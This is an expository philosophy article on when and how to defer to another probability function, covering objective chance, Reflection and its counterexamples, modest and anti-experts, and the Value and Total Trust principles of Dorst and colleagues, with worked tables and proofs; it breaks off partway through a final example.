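# Trusting another probability function more than your own

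## Probabilities, unknown functions and reasons to trust one

Formal epistemology is the part of philosophy that uses probability theory to study belief. In this field, deferring to someone means letting their probabilities guide your own, as people do daily with weather forecasts and medical prognoses. The theory treats the adviser as a second set of probabilities, which may belong to a person or come from something without opinions, such as the physical chance that an atom will decay within the hour.

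Suppose you think rain tomorrow is 50% likely, and in an hour a forecaster will announce her own probability. You have followed her forecasts for a while, and you expect her to say either 80% or 20%, each equally likely. You have to decide how to respond to each figure, and you can do most of that before you hear her forecast.

### Credence, conditioning and expectation

Your 50% is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three things people mean by "probability": how strongly the evidence supports a claim, how confident some person is of it, and a physical feature of the world, such as a radium atom's tendency to decay, that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Credence is the second of these, and a person might defer to either of the other two.

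Credences must obey three rules. None is negative, the credences in all the separate possibilities add up to 1, and the credence in a claim is the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true. An assignment of numbers that obeys these rules is a probability function. A common argument for the rules uses bets. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone has credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation, so they will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. If they buy both, they spend $105 and collect $100 whether or not the claim is true, so they are certain to lose $5.

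The rain case has four possibilities, and you might spread your credence over them like this:

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| She announces 80% | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| She announces 20% | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The conditional probability of rain given that she announces 80% is your credence in both together divided by your credence in the announcement, which is 0.40 / 0.50, or 80%. When she announces 80%, you condition on it by setting the bottom row to zero and scaling up the top row until it sums to 1, keeping the four-to-one ratio of rain to dry. The whole table of probabilities you had beforehand is your prior. A prior is relative to a piece of evidence, so whatever you believe after the forecast is your prior for the next thing you learn.

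An expectation is an average weighted by credence. If you are sure that a forecaster will announce either 80% or 20%, and you give the two equal credence, your expectation of her figure is 50%, even though you are sure she will not announce 50%. You can take the expectation of any uncertain quantity, such as rainfall in millimetres. Credence is a special case of expectation. If a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0, your credence in a claim is your expectation of that number, which is why some philosophers describe a credence as an estimate of a truth value.

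### The expert as an unknown quantity

All the theory that follows depends on treating the forecaster's probability as a fact about the world that you do not yet know, like tomorrow's temperature at noon. You can then have credences about what her probability is and how it is related to the weather.

The rules of probability don't require you to move to 80% when she announces 80%. The four people below all start at 50% for rain and think the two announcements are equally likely.

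| Attitude to the forecaster | 80% and rain | 80% and dry | 20% and rain | 20% and dry | Credence in rain after hearing "80%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts her figure | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 80% |
| Moves part of the way | 0.325 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 65% |
| Ignores her | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Moves the other way | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 20% |

The four people agree about the weather and about what she is likely to announce. They disagree only about how the two are connected, which determines whether they trust her. The person in the bottom row regards her as an anti-expert, someone whose probabilities point away from the truth. All four are coherent, and none of them can expect to end up more confident of rain than they are now. The person who moves part of the way will go to either 65% or 35%, which average 50%.

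The number an expert announces plays no direct part in ordinary conditioning, which can seem odd. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, gives the example of a weather app that reports, to the user's complete surprise, a 30% chance of a hurricane in London. If the user conditions on the report, their new credence depends on how likely they thought a hurricane was and how likely they thought that exact report was, with and without a hurricane on the way. The 30 serves only to identify the report. Roussos thinks this misses something about expert testimony, which contains a number that one's credence ought to be close to. A defender of conditioning can answer that the user should respond to everything about the report, including who made it and in what context. On either view, a principle of deference picks out some of the coherent ways to connect an expert's figure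 with the world and rules out others.

The principal is the reasoner deciding whether to defer, and π is the principal's probability function, which is fixed and known. P is the expert's probability function. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) treats P as short for a description, "the expert's probabilities, whatever they are", so unlike π it can refer to different functions in different circumstances, much as "the winner of the next election", unlike a name, can refer to different people. The "expert" need not be knowledgeable; P can stand for a fool's credences, which the principal will have good reason not to trust.

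### The probability frame

To reason about an unknown probability function, one needs a list of the functions it might be. A probability frame provides this list by giving a set of possible worlds and the expert's probability function at each of them. The smallest interesting example, from Dorst and colleagues, has two worlds, a and b. Here the expert function is the credence that the principal's evidence makes rational. Because the evidence is ambiguous, the principal cannot be sure what that credence is.

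| | Expert's credence in a | Expert's credence in b |
|---|---|---|
| If a is the actual world | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| If b is the actual world | 0.4 | 0.6 |

In the top row, a is actual, and the rational response to the evidence is to be 70% confident of a and 30% confident of b. In the bottom row, b is actual, and the rational response is to be 40% confident of a and 60% confident of b. Each row sums to 1 because it is a complete probability function. The columns don't have to sum to 1, and here they sum to 1.1 and 0.9. In the left-hand column, the expert function assigns a higher probability to a when a is true (0.7) than when it is false (0.4), so its value carries some information about which world is actual.

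Claims about the expert are sets of worlds, just as claims about the weather are. "The expert's credence in a is 0.7" is true at a and false at b, so within this frame it is equivalent to the claim that a is actual. At a, the expert function therefore assigns only 0.7 to the claim that its own credence in a is 0.7, and 0.3 to the claim that the rational credence is something else. Philosophers call such an expert modest because it assigns a probability below 1 to the claim that it is the expert function. Gallow's *Local and Global Deference* uses the same construction, a map from worlds to probability functions written as a square matrix with one row per world.

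The rain case also gives a frame, with four worlds. Suppose the forecaster knows which figure she is about to announce. In both worlds where she announces 80%, her function gives 0.8 to "80% and rain", 0.2 to "80% and dry", and 0 to the other two. She is unsure about the weather but knows what her own probabilities are, so she is not modest.

The frame describes only the expert. The principal has a separate probability distribution, π, over the same worlds. It need not match any of the rows, since a principal may know that they are not the best-informed person. Suppose that in the two-world frame π gives 0.5 to each world. The principal's expectation of the expert's credence in a is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.55, slightly more than the principal's own credence. The two are equal only if π gives a exactly 4/7. Someone who plans to adopt a forecaster's probability of rain must already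 have a credence equal to the probability they expect the forecaster to give. In the two-world case, the principal should not plan to adopt the expert's credence, because learning that it is 0.7 reveals that a is actual, and the principal should then be certain of a. Modest experts therefore pose a problem for Reflection, the principle that one should simply adopt the expert's probabilities on learning them.

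For simplicity, the model has finitely many worlds and assumes that a single precise probability function captures the expert's opinions at each world, although a real forecaster's opinions may be vague.

### Why another function might be better

Christensen (2007) says in *Epistemology of Disagreement* that human beliefs fall short because people have limited evidence and do not always respond to it in the best way. An adviser can have more evidence than you or respond to it better. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, makes the same distinction using a local weather forecaster. When he sets his credence in rain to hers, he defers both to her information, which includes all of his and more, and to her judgement, meaning the way she forms opinions from that information. Philosophers commonly use Ned Hall's terms "database expert" for an adviser who knows more and "analyst expert"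 for one who is better at judging what the evidence supports.

Elga separates the forecaster's information from her judgement by considering cases where only one is deficient. Suppose first that she has plenty of meteorological data but is plainly drunk. Her information is still good but her judgement is impaired, so a man consulting her should defer to her judgement only in part. Now suppose that she is sober and reasons perfectly, but does not know that he has secretly been seeding the clouds. He is sure that her probability for rain is low, say 5%. Copying that figure would be a mistake, and so would ignoring her. Roughly, he should combine her judgement with his own information by adopting the credence she would have if she learned about the seeding.

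You might trust a colleague's probabilities more than your own because she has more data or because she is better at interpreting it. If she merely has more data, you no longer need her opinion once she shares the data with you. But if she is better at interpreting it, you still want to know what she concluded, even after you have seen the same data.

An adviser may also have started from a better prior. Suppose two people watch a coin land heads three times in a row, and each thinks the coin is either fair or weighted to land heads 90% of the time. One began with a 1% credence that it was weighted, the other with 50%. Three heads have probability 0.729 if the coin is weighted and 0.125 if it is fair, so after conditioning the first person is about 6% confident that the coin is weighted and the second about 85%. They saw the same tosses and calculated correctly, so the difference comes from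 their priors. Priors can even determine whether evidence raises or lowers confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that seeing a hundred black ravens would make a reasoner with some coherent priors more confident that the next raven will be black, and a reasoner with other coherent priors less confident.

Bayesians disagree about whether one prior can be better than another. Subjective Bayesians hold that every coherent prior is permissible, while objective Bayesians add further requirements, usually some form of even-handedness between possibilities. On the subjective view, a person who prefers someone else's prior cannot mean that their own was irrational. They must mean something else, perhaps that the other prior will prove more accurate. This is awkward to believe, since they can judge accuracy only by using probabilities from the prior they are thinking of giving up.

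In practice the three advantages overlap. A coin dealer's prior about weighted coins comes mostly from coins she has already handled, and to that extent her better prior is just more evidence. Good judgement is also hard to separate from a good prior. If a reasoner conditions without error, the conditional probabilities in the prior already determine how evidence bears on a claim, so an analyst expert of that kind is simply someone with a better prior. Better processing is a separate advantage only among reasoners who can miscalculate, overlook things or be impaired, as all humans can.

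### What one might defer to

The candidates differ in which of these advantages they have. Objective chance is the classic case. Under the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle, as Gallow states it, your credence in a claim, given that its chance is x, should be x, unless you have an extraordinary kind of evidence. Your future self will usually have today's evidence and more, though Elga describes one man who will have forgotten in a year that he had sushi this morning, and another who expects to be drunk by midnight and sure that he can drive. The rational response to your evidence uses no information that you lack, so its only advantage is in judgement. A specialist may have all three advantages, but only within a subject. In an example from Dorst and colleagues, you may defer to the weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas.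 An AI system may be ahead of a person in evidence, processing and prior, or in only some of them, and its prior comes from a training process that the person may know little about.

Even deference limited to one subject may extend beyond it. Elga credits Rich Thomason with the observation that almost any sort of evidence could turn out to bear on the weather, so deferring completely to a forecaster about rain may mean deferring to them about how to weigh evidence of every kind.

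One question is what deference is. Dorst and colleagues use the word for whatever relation ought to hold between your opinions and those of something worth deferring to, and do not claim to be analysing an ordinary notion. The rival principles are rival accounts of that relation. Another question is when deference is rational. Elga thinks complete deference seldom is. He would follow his forecaster if she were confident of snow, but if she were confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she had gone mad. He adds that even a perfect adviser does not deserve absolute trust, because nobody should be certain of their own ability to identify good advisers.

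The remaining question is how far to move when you trust someone only in part. Elga splits it into two questions, how highly to rate the adviser and what to do with her opinion given that rating. He declines to answer the first because he considers it as large as the question of when evidence supports a hypothesis. But the rating needs some basis beyond coherence. The person in the rain table who moves to 65% on hearing "80%" is as coherent as the one who moves all the way to 80%, and coherence gives no reason to prefer 65% to 70%.

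## Adopting the other function's probabilities exactly

The simplest way to defer to someone is to copy all their probabilities, as Reflection requires. Written as a formula, the principle is:

π(A | P = ρ) = ρ(A)

You "reflect" the expert if, on the supposition that the expert's probability function is ρ, your probability for any claim A is whatever ρ assigns to A. This must hold for every function ρ that you think the expert might have.

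### Objective chance as the expert

In the best-known version of the principle, the expert is objective chance. David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), introduces it with questions about a coin to be tossed at noon. You are sure that the coin has a 50% chance of landing heads and you know nothing else relevant, so your credence in heads should be 50%. Lewis then adds evidence that seems to favour heads. The coin's centre of mass is off, and 86 of 100 earlier tosses landed heads. If you are still sure that the chance is 50%, he thinks your credence should stay at 50%, because the earlier tosses bear on this one only through what they indicate about the chance. But if a fairly reliable witness tells you that afternoon that the coin fell heads, your credence should be close to 100%, even though you are still sure that the chance just before noon was 50%.

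Lewis calls the record of earlier tosses admissible evidence and the witness's report inadmissible. His Principal Principle is that a reasonable initial credence in A, given that the chance of A at some time is x and given any admissible evidence, equals x. He does not define admissibility, but he suggests that facts about history up to that time are generally admissible, as are facts about how chance depends on history. He points out that the principle would be empty if nothing were admissible and inconsistent if everything were.

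The x in the principle has to be a number. If you put in the description "the chance of A, whatever it is", the supposition becomes "the chance of A is the chance of A", which is trivially true, so supposing it changes nothing. Your credence in heads would then have to equal the coin's actual chance even if you had no idea what that was. Reflection needs ρ as well as P for the same reason. You can plan to match only particular functions, each on the supposition that it is the expert's.

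### What you must already believe

Reflection is a rule about suppositions, but it also constrains what you believe now. Your credence in A is an average of your credences in A given each function the expert might have, weighted by how likely you think each function is. If you reflect the expert, you can replace each of those conditional credences with the expert's own figure:

π(A) = Σ π(P = ρ) × π(A | P = ρ) = Σ π(P = ρ) × ρ(A)

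The sum on the right is your expectation of the expert's probability for A, so your present credence must equal that expectation.

Lewis ends his questionnaire with a case of this kind. You are 27% confident that the coin's chance of heads is 50%, 22% confident that it is 35%, and 51% confident that it is 80%. Your credence in heads should be 0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80, or 62%. If it were 40% while those confidences stayed the same, you could not be planning to match the chance on learning it, even if you said you were. Similarly, if you are sure that an expert's probability will be higher than yours, reflecting her requires you to raise yours before she announces it.

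Matching your expectation of the expert is necessary for reflecting her but not sufficient. The person in the rain table who ignores the forecaster satisfies this rule, yet he stays at 50% whatever she announces.

### Your own later credences

Bas van Fraassen named Reflection in "Belief and the Will" (1984), where the expert is your future self. Your credence in a claim today, conditional on your having credence r in it at some later date, must be r. Van Fraassen presented this as a requirement of rationality, so anyone who declined to trust their later opinions would be making a mistake, whatever their reasons.

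He defended it with an argument about bets made at different times. Suppose a commuter thinks there is a 50% probability that tomorrow she will be 80% confident that her train will be late. Conditional on her having that confidence tomorrow, her credence today that the train will be late is only 60%. A bookie who knows these figures but nothing about trains can offer her three trades, each of which she considers fair at the time.

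| Trade | If her credence tomorrow is 80% | If it is anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Today she sells, for $60, a ticket worth $100 if the train is late. The sale is off unless her credence tomorrow is 80%. | +$60 | $0 |
| Tomorrow, if her credence is 80%, she buys back an identical ticket for $80. | −$80 | $0 |
| Today she pays $5 for a ticket worth $10 if her credence tomorrow is 80%. | +$5 | −$5 |
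| Total | −$15 | −$5 |

The two train tickets cancel out, so she loses money whether or not the train is late. If her conditional credence had been above 80% instead of below it, the bookie could have made money by reversing the trades on the train.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss, and philosophers disagree about what one shows when the bets are spread over two days. David Christensen objected in 1991 that a bookie can also guarantee a loss for a married couple who disagree. If a wife is 60% confident that the train will be late and her husband is 80% confident, the bookie can buy a ticket from her for $60 that pays $100 if the train is late, and sell the same kind of ticket to him for $80. The household loses $20 either way, but nobody concludes that spouses must agree to be rational. A defender can reply that one person has to answer for her whole plan in a way that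 two people do not. But that reply assumes what the argument was supposed to prove, which is that she should treat her present and later opinions as parts of one plan.

### Foreseen forgetting and foreseen distortion

Reflection also follows from ordinary probability theory, without any bets, if you make some assumptions about how you will learn. Suppose there is a list of things you might learn by tomorrow, exactly one of which is true, and you are certain that you will learn the true one, keep everything you know now, and condition on the new item. Suppose also that you know what your credences are today. If the true item is E, your function tomorrow will be ρ = π(· | E). Since ρ gives E probability 1, no other item could have led you to it, so tomorrow's function P is ρ exactly when E is true. So π(A | P = ρ) = π(A | E) = ρ(A), as Reflection requires. The familiar counterexamples each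 break one of these assumptions.

William Talbott's example involves ordinary forgetting. Say you had spaghetti last night and are 99% sure of it. You eat spaghetti about one night in ten, so in a year, when you have forgotten this dinner, your credence that you had spaghetti on that date will be about 10%. On the supposition that it will be 10%, your credence now is still 99%. The 10% will be a sensible response to what you remember then, so you don't expect to become irrational. The example instead violates the assumption that you will keep everything you know now. A bookie could sell you a ticket that pays $100 if you had spaghetti last night for $99, then buy it back in a year for $10, but it would be absurd to avoid that loss by becoming less sure today of what you ate.

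Christensen's counterexample is a drug that makes people extremely confident that they can fly. Suppose you have just taken it and you know what it does. In an hour, your credence that you can fly will be 99%. Yet your credence now that you will be able to fly then, on the supposition that your later credence will be 99%, is close to zero. Reflection requires you to be confident now that you will be able to fly in an hour, which would be unreasonable. The case violates the assumption that your later credences will come from your present ones by conditioning. You lose no evidence, but the drug will change your credences without giving you any reason to change them.

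Both cases also conflict with the expectation rule. You are certain that your future credence will be 10% in one case and 99% in the other, so the rule would require you to have that credence now.

R. A. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection* (2009), distinguishes Dutch books that reveal incoherence from those that reveal self-doubt. The ticket buyer who was certain to lose $5 had inconsistent valuations at a single moment, whereas the person who has taken the drug rightly expects to think badly in an hour. The bookie profits from her later state, and changing her present beliefs to match it would add a second mistake.

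Van Fraassen (1995) later defended Reflection without using Dutch books, and observed that most of the critics' cases resemble the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would leave him unfit to judge. His view of what it is to state a credence may support the principle better than the Dutch books did. As Green and Hitchcock explain in *Reflections on reflection* (1994), van Fraassen is a voluntarist. He thinks that when you say rain is 80% likely you are committing yourself, whereas a descriptivist thinks you are only reporting a fact about yourself. If stating a credence is like making a promise, it's odd to state one while announcing that you will disregard whatever you think tomorrow. But a commitment to follow your own reasoning doesn't extend to opinions you reach in some other way, just as a promise to drive a friend home doesn't commit you to driving drunk. So voluntarism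 supports Reflection only for later opinions that you now expect to form well. Reflection then describes what it is to trust your future self, and whether you should do so depends on what you expect to happen to you.

The derivation can also fail when you forget nothing and take no drugs. *The Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock and the New Rational Reflection Principle* (Elga 2013) discusses a clock face without numerals that you see only briefly. In a simplified version, the hand can point at any of sixty positions, and you can see its position to within one. If the hand is at 20, you learn that it is at 19, 20 or 21, and you should give each a third of your credence. If it is at 21, you learn that it is at 20, 21 or 22. These propositions overlap, so more than one of the propositions you might learn is true, but the derivation assumed that exactly one is. You also can't tell which one you have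 learned, because if you knew that your evidence was "19, 20 or 21", you could work out that the hand was at 20. So even if your credences are rational, you are unsure what the rational credences are.

### One probability or the whole function

The versions of the principle that Lewis and van Fraassen stated concern one probability at a time, while the formula at the start of this section concerns the expert's entire function. Gallow calls these local and global deference. You defer locally if your credence in A, given that the expert's probability for A is n, is always n. You defer globally if your credence in A, given everything about the expert's function, is the probability that function assigns to A. ("Local" here refers to how much of the expert's function you suppose you know. In "local trust" it means trust limited to one subject, such as the weather.)

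Global deference implies local deference. Suppose many complete probability functions give rain 70%. If you would be 70% confident of rain given that any particular one of them is the expert's, you will be 70% confident given only that one of them is hers. Local deference does not imply global deference, as Haim Gaifman showed with a frame of three worlds in "A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities" (1988).

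| | Expert's credence in 1 | Expert's credence in 2 | Expert's credence in 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If 1 is actual | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| If 2 is actual | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| If 3 is actual | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Suppose you give each world a third of your credence. The expert gives "1 or 2" a probability of 1/2 at worlds 2 and 3. If you learn only that this probability is 1/2, you are left with worlds 2 and 3, equally likely, and "1 or 2" is true only at world 2, so your credence in it is also 1/2. Your credence matches the expert's probability in the same way for every other claim about the three worlds. But if you learn the expert's whole function, you learn which world is actual. Given the middle row, you are certain of world 2, but that row gives world 2 a probability of only 1/2.

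Gallow proves that the two kinds of deference differ only in frames containing a circle like this one. The circle must have at least three worlds, and at each of them the expert must put half its probability on the actual world and half on the next one round. The principal must also spread their credence evenly over each circle. This works because the expert gives a claim probability 1/2 at just those worlds where its truth value differs from its value at the next world. Going round the circle, the claim changes from true to false as often as from false to true, so it is true at half of those worlds.

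He concludes that the two kinds of deference are equivalent for all philosophical purposes, and gives two arguments. The first is that adding an irrelevant coin toss should not make an expert less worthy of deference, but it destroys the example. Suppose each world is split into a heads version and a tails version, and the expert treats the coin as fair and independent of everything else. The expert gives the claim "1, or 2 with heads" probability 1/4 only at the two versions of world 2, so to defer locally you would have to give "heads" a credence of 1/4 once you knew that 2 was actual. The matching claim with tails would require you to give "tails" 1/4 as well, so the two credences would add up to 1/2 when they should add up to 1.

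His other argument is about what happens when you learn the expert's evidence. At world 1 the expert has ruled out only world 3. If you learn that too, your credence covers only two worlds of the circle, and local deference fails. It would be strange to defer to someone only until you learned what they knew. Unlike the coin argument, this one depends on the premise that deference should survive such a discovery, which is plausible for chance and for a rational response to your evidence. Together, the two arguments make it hard to see why anyone would accept the principle for single probabilities but reject it for whole functions.

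### Experts who might not be the expert

In Gaifman's frame, at every world, the expert is only half sure which function is the expert's. It is a modest expert, and no one can reflect a modest expert. The proof takes a few lines. Suppose you think that P might be ρ, and that ρ is modest, so ρ(P = ρ) is less than 1. Reflection holds for every claim, including the claim that P = ρ. Putting that claim in place of A gives

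π(P = ρ | P = ρ) = ρ(P = ρ)

The left-hand side is 1, because anything is certain given that it is true. The right-hand side is less than 1, so no coherent π satisfies the equation.

Suppose Alice wants to treat the better of two forecasters, Bob and Carol, as her expert, without knowing which of them it is. Bob is 80% sure that he is the better one. On the supposition that Bob is the expert, Alice has to be certain that he is. But if she copied all his probabilities, she would be only 80% sure of it, so she can't copy them all, however good a forecaster Bob is. The same problem arises if Bob is 99.9% sure, or if Alice is nearly certain that the expert is someone else with no such doubts. As Dorst and colleagues put it, you can reflect an expert only if you are sure that the expert is immodest, meaning certain of being the expert.

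Chance, like people, may be modest, so the difficulty may not come only from people's lack of self-confidence. Lewis raised it at the end of his 1980 paper. He was attracted to the view, which he called broadly Humean, that all the facts about the world come down to particular matters of fact, so that two worlds that match in everything that happens also match in their chances. On one version of this view, the chances are whatever best fits the whole pattern of outcomes, past and future. Lewis saw that this conflicted with his Principal Principle, which implies that the true theory of chance has a chance of 1. But long before the pattern is complete, there is some chance that a different pattern will come about and make a different theory of chance true.

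A crude version of the Humean view makes the conflict easy to calculate. Suppose a world has only four coin tosses in its entire history, and the chance of heads is the proportion of heads among the four. If two of them land heads, the chance of heads on each toss is 1/2, and before the first toss the chance of four heads is 1/16. But if all four had landed heads, the chance of heads would have been 1. Given that the chance is 1/2, you can therefore be certain that there will not be four heads, while the Principal Principle requires a credence of 1/16 in that outcome. Philosophers call such outcomes undermining futures. The chance function in this example assigns only 6/16 to exactly two heads, and therefore only 6/16 to its being the chance function.

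### What the expert would think if told

The usual repair keeps the idea of copying but changes what you copy. Under New Reflection, given that the expert's function is ρ, you adopt the probabilities that ρ would have after learning that very fact:

π(A | P = ρ) = ρ(A | P = ρ)

This removes the contradiction. If A is the claim that P = ρ, both sides are now 1.

Hall (in *Correcting the guide to objective chance*, 1994) and Lewis (also in 1994) proposed the repair for chance, and Elga later proposed the corresponding one for rational credence. They argued that when you suppose that ρ is the expert's function, you suppose something to which a modest ρ gives probability less than 1. Within the supposition, you therefore have more information than the expert, and copying the expert's probabilities would ignore it. So you should first condition ρ on that information. Similarly, you would not copy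 the probabilities of a forecaster who did not know that you were seeding the clouds.

Suppose Bob is 80% confident that he is a better forecaster than Carol. He thinks rain is 75% likely if he is the better forecaster and 50% likely if Carol is, so his overall confidence in rain is 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 50% = 70%. According to New Reflection, when Alice supposes that Bob is the expert, she should adopt 75%. The 70% that Bob announces is lower because it allows for the possibility that Carol is the better forecaster, which Alice has set aside.

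In the world with four tosses, the claim that the first two both land heads has a chance of 1/4. New Reflection replaces this with the chance given that exactly two of the four tosses land heads, which is 1/6. The adjustment is large because the history is short. With a million tosses, half of them heads, the adjusted figure would be about 0.24999975, and no experiment would detect the difference from 1/4, so the old principle could be an excellent approximation even if it is wrong about chance.

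Jenann Ismael's *Raid Dissolving the Big Bad Bug* (2008) argues that chance does not need the repair. On her view, the problem depends on the false assumption that you can use information about chance to guide your credences only by conditioning on the theory of chance you are using. If you can use the theory without conditioning on it, its probabilities need not clash with the supposition that it is true. This answer concerns chance and does not affect the proof about Bob, since Alice can suppose that Bob is the better forecaster, and it is fair to ask what she should believe on that supposition.

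If you are certain that the expert is immodest, New Reflection is the same principle as Reflection, because conditioning ρ on something it is already certain of changes nothing. Otherwise, New Reflection requires you to reflect what Dorst and colleagues, following Robert Stalnaker, call the informed expert. This is the probability function the expert would have if it learned that it was the expert, which would remove its modesty. But you usually learn the expert's actual opinions, which include its doubts about whether it is the expert, and New Reflection places almost no limits on what you may think of those opinions.

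### An anti-expert who passes the test

Dorst and colleagues show how little it demands with two worlds, a and b, and a principal who gives each of them 0.5.

| | Expert's credence in a | Expert's credence in b |
|---|---|---|
| If a is actual | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| If b is actual | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Whichever world is actual, the expert assigns probability 0.8 to the other one. The principal knows this because it is part of the frame. If the principal heard that the expert was 80% confident of a, they could conclude that a was false.

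The principal nevertheless satisfies New Reflection. The expert has the top-row function only at world a, so the principal is certain of a given that the expert has that function. Conditioning the top-row function on the same fact raises its probability for a from 0.2 to 1, so the two agree. The same reasoning applies to the bottom row.

This reasoning doesn't depend on the figures 0.2 and 0.8. In any frame where the expert has a different function at each world, supposing that the expert has a particular function settles which world is actual. As long as that function gives the actual world a probability above zero, both it and the principal's function give that world probability 1 when conditioned on which function is the expert's. New Reflection then reduces to the requirement that 1 = 1, so every principal who leaves all the worlds open satisfies it, even if the expert gives the actual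 world a probability of one in a million. The same holds for the expert in the earlier two-world frame, whose credence in a is 0.7 when a is true and 0.4 when it is false, so New Reflection doesn't distinguish that expert from an anti-expert.

It would be perverse to say that the principal defers to the expert in this example. If someone offers an even-money bet on a or b, the expert will always back the world that isn't actual and lose. The principal can do better by picking at random. The principal's credences are also closer to the truth, since they give the actual world 0.5 and the expert's give it 0.2. The principal has no secret information that would explain the gap, because each of them is certain only that one of the two worlds is actual.

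Dorst and colleagues grant that some experts may be unable to have this structure. The correct account of objective chance, for instance, might rule it out. But P can also stand for a fool's credences, which could have this structure even if no real expert's could. A theory of deference ought to imply that the principal does not defer to the fool, and New Reflection does not imply this.

The unmarked clock is a similar case that doesn't involve a fool. If the hand is at 20, the rational credence is spread evenly over 19, 20 and 21, so the claim that the hand is at an even-numbered position gets 1/3. If the hand is at 21, the credence is spread over 20, 21 and 22, and the claim gets 2/3. The rational credence in the claim is therefore high exactly when the claim is false. Someone who starts with equal credence in all sixty positions satisfies New Reflection here, but on this claim they should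 expect to do better with their own 50% than with the rational credence. Perhaps this means that the simplified model is wrong about what it is rational to believe after a glimpse, but New Reflection gives no reason to reject the model.

These cases show that satisfying New Reflection is not sufficient for deference. It may still be necessary, and Dorst and colleagues accept that it is. Suppose Alice knew that Bob was the expert and that he would be 75% confident of rain if he learned that he was, but she settled on 40% without any evidence that he lacked. She could not attribute the difference to Bob's modesty, because 75% is how confident he would be once he knew he was the expert, so she would be disagreeing with him about the weather. But New Reflection does not require the expert's actual opinions, doubts included, to go up and down with the truth. Dorst and colleagues add such a requirement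 with Total Trust, which they derive from the question of whether you would let the expert place your bets.

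## Letting the other function decide

New Reflection doesn't rule out the anti-expert, but nobody would let an anti-expert bet on their behalf. Dorst and colleagues build their account of deference on this observation. They propose that you defer to an expert if, for any decision you might face, you would rather have it made with the expert's probabilities than with your own. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney.

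### Decisions made on your behalf

They call the principle Value. To state it exactly, let an option be anything with a payoff at each world, measured in your own utility, and let a decision be a finite set of options. At each world, the expert picks an option with the highest expected utility according to its probabilities there. The expert contributes only the probabilities, so the theory doesn't cover a delegate who would use the power of attorney to enrich herself.

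You don't know which world is actual, so you don't know what the expert will pick, but you can still work out what delegating is worth to you. Write S_w for the option that the expert picks at world w. Its payoff at that world is S_w(w), and your expected utility from delegating is

E_π(S) = Σ π(w) × S_w(w)

The world determines both what the expert chooses and how that choice turns out. You satisfy Value if, for every decision, your expected utility for letting the expert choose is at least as high as your expected utility for each of the options.

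If the anti-expert is used to choose between even-money bets on a and b, with one unit of utility at stake, the chosen bet always loses, so delegating the choice has a utility of −1. Someone who gives each world probability 0.5 expects a utility of 0 from either bet, so that person does not value the anti-expert.

### Moving with the expert's estimates

Value is hard to check directly because it covers every possible decision. Total Trust is a condition on your opinions alone. For every quantity X and every number t,

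E_π(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

Here E_π is your expectation and E(X) is the expert's expectation of X, whatever value that takes. If X is tomorrow's rainfall, then supposing the expert expects at least 10 millimetres, you must too. If X is 1 when it rains and 0 when it doesn't, then supposing her probability for rain is at least 80%, yours must be too. Replacing X with −X gives the same rule for low estimates, so supposing hers is at most t, yours must be too.

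The thresholds allow for modest experts. Bob is 70% confident of rain but would be 75% confident if he knew that he was a better forecaster than Carol. Suppose Carol's probability is 40%, and Alice learns that the better forecaster's probability is at least 70%. If Bob learned this too, he could infer that he was the better forecaster, and his probability would rise to 75%, which is still at least 70%. Alice can therefore also be at least 70% confident. If she had to match his 70% exactly, she would be adopting a probability that Bob himself would abandon if he learned what she has learned.

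Dorst and colleagues find it plausible that learning that an expert's estimate is high would only raise that estimate. Some probability functions behave differently, and Total Trust excludes them.

### Why the two principles are equivalent

Dorst and colleagues prove that, in any frame with finitely many worlds, a principal values an expert if and only if the principal totally trusts it. One half of the proof needs only a simple choice. Take any quantity X, measured in utility, and any number t, and let the options be to receive X or to receive t for certain. The expert takes X when its estimate of X is at least t, and otherwise takes the sure t. (If its estimate is exactly t, either option is acceptable, and Value applies however the expert breaks the tie.) Let q be your probability that the expert's estimate is at least t. Then

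E_π(S) = q × E_π(X | E(X) ≥ t) + (1 − q) × t

If you satisfy Value, this must be at least t, since you could have taken the sure t yourself. Subtracting t from both sides leaves

q × (E_π(X | E(X) ≥ t) − t) ≥ 0

If q is above zero, the expression in brackets can't be negative, which is what Total Trust requires. If q is zero, you are sure that the expert's estimate is below t, so the principle doesn't apply.

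Conversely, suppose you totally trust the expert and have two options, A and B. Let D be the payoff of B minus the payoff of A, and suppose the expert picks B if its expectation of D is at least 0, and A otherwise. Delegating gives you the same payoff as taking A unless the expert picks B, in which case you get D more. By Total Trust with t = 0, your expectation of D given that the expert picks B is at least 0, so delegating is at least as good as taking A.

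Delegating differs from taking B only when the expert's expectation of −D is above 0. With finitely many worlds, that expectation has a smallest possible positive value, so being above 0 is the same as being at least that value. Total Trust then makes your own expectation of −D positive in those cases, so delegating is also at least as good as taking B. Dorst and colleagues give the longer argument needed for an expert who breaks ties differently at different worlds.

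The argument fails when there are three options. The expert picks B only if B beats both A and C, so its choice of B reveals two facts, but Total Trust covers only one threshold at a time. The proof for decisions with three or more options depends on what a trustworthy expert has to be like.

### A modest expert worth trusting

Dorst and colleagues illustrate their principle with this frame:

| | Expert's credence in a | Expert's credence in b |
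|---|---|---|
| If a is actual | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| If b is actual | 0.2 | 0.8 |

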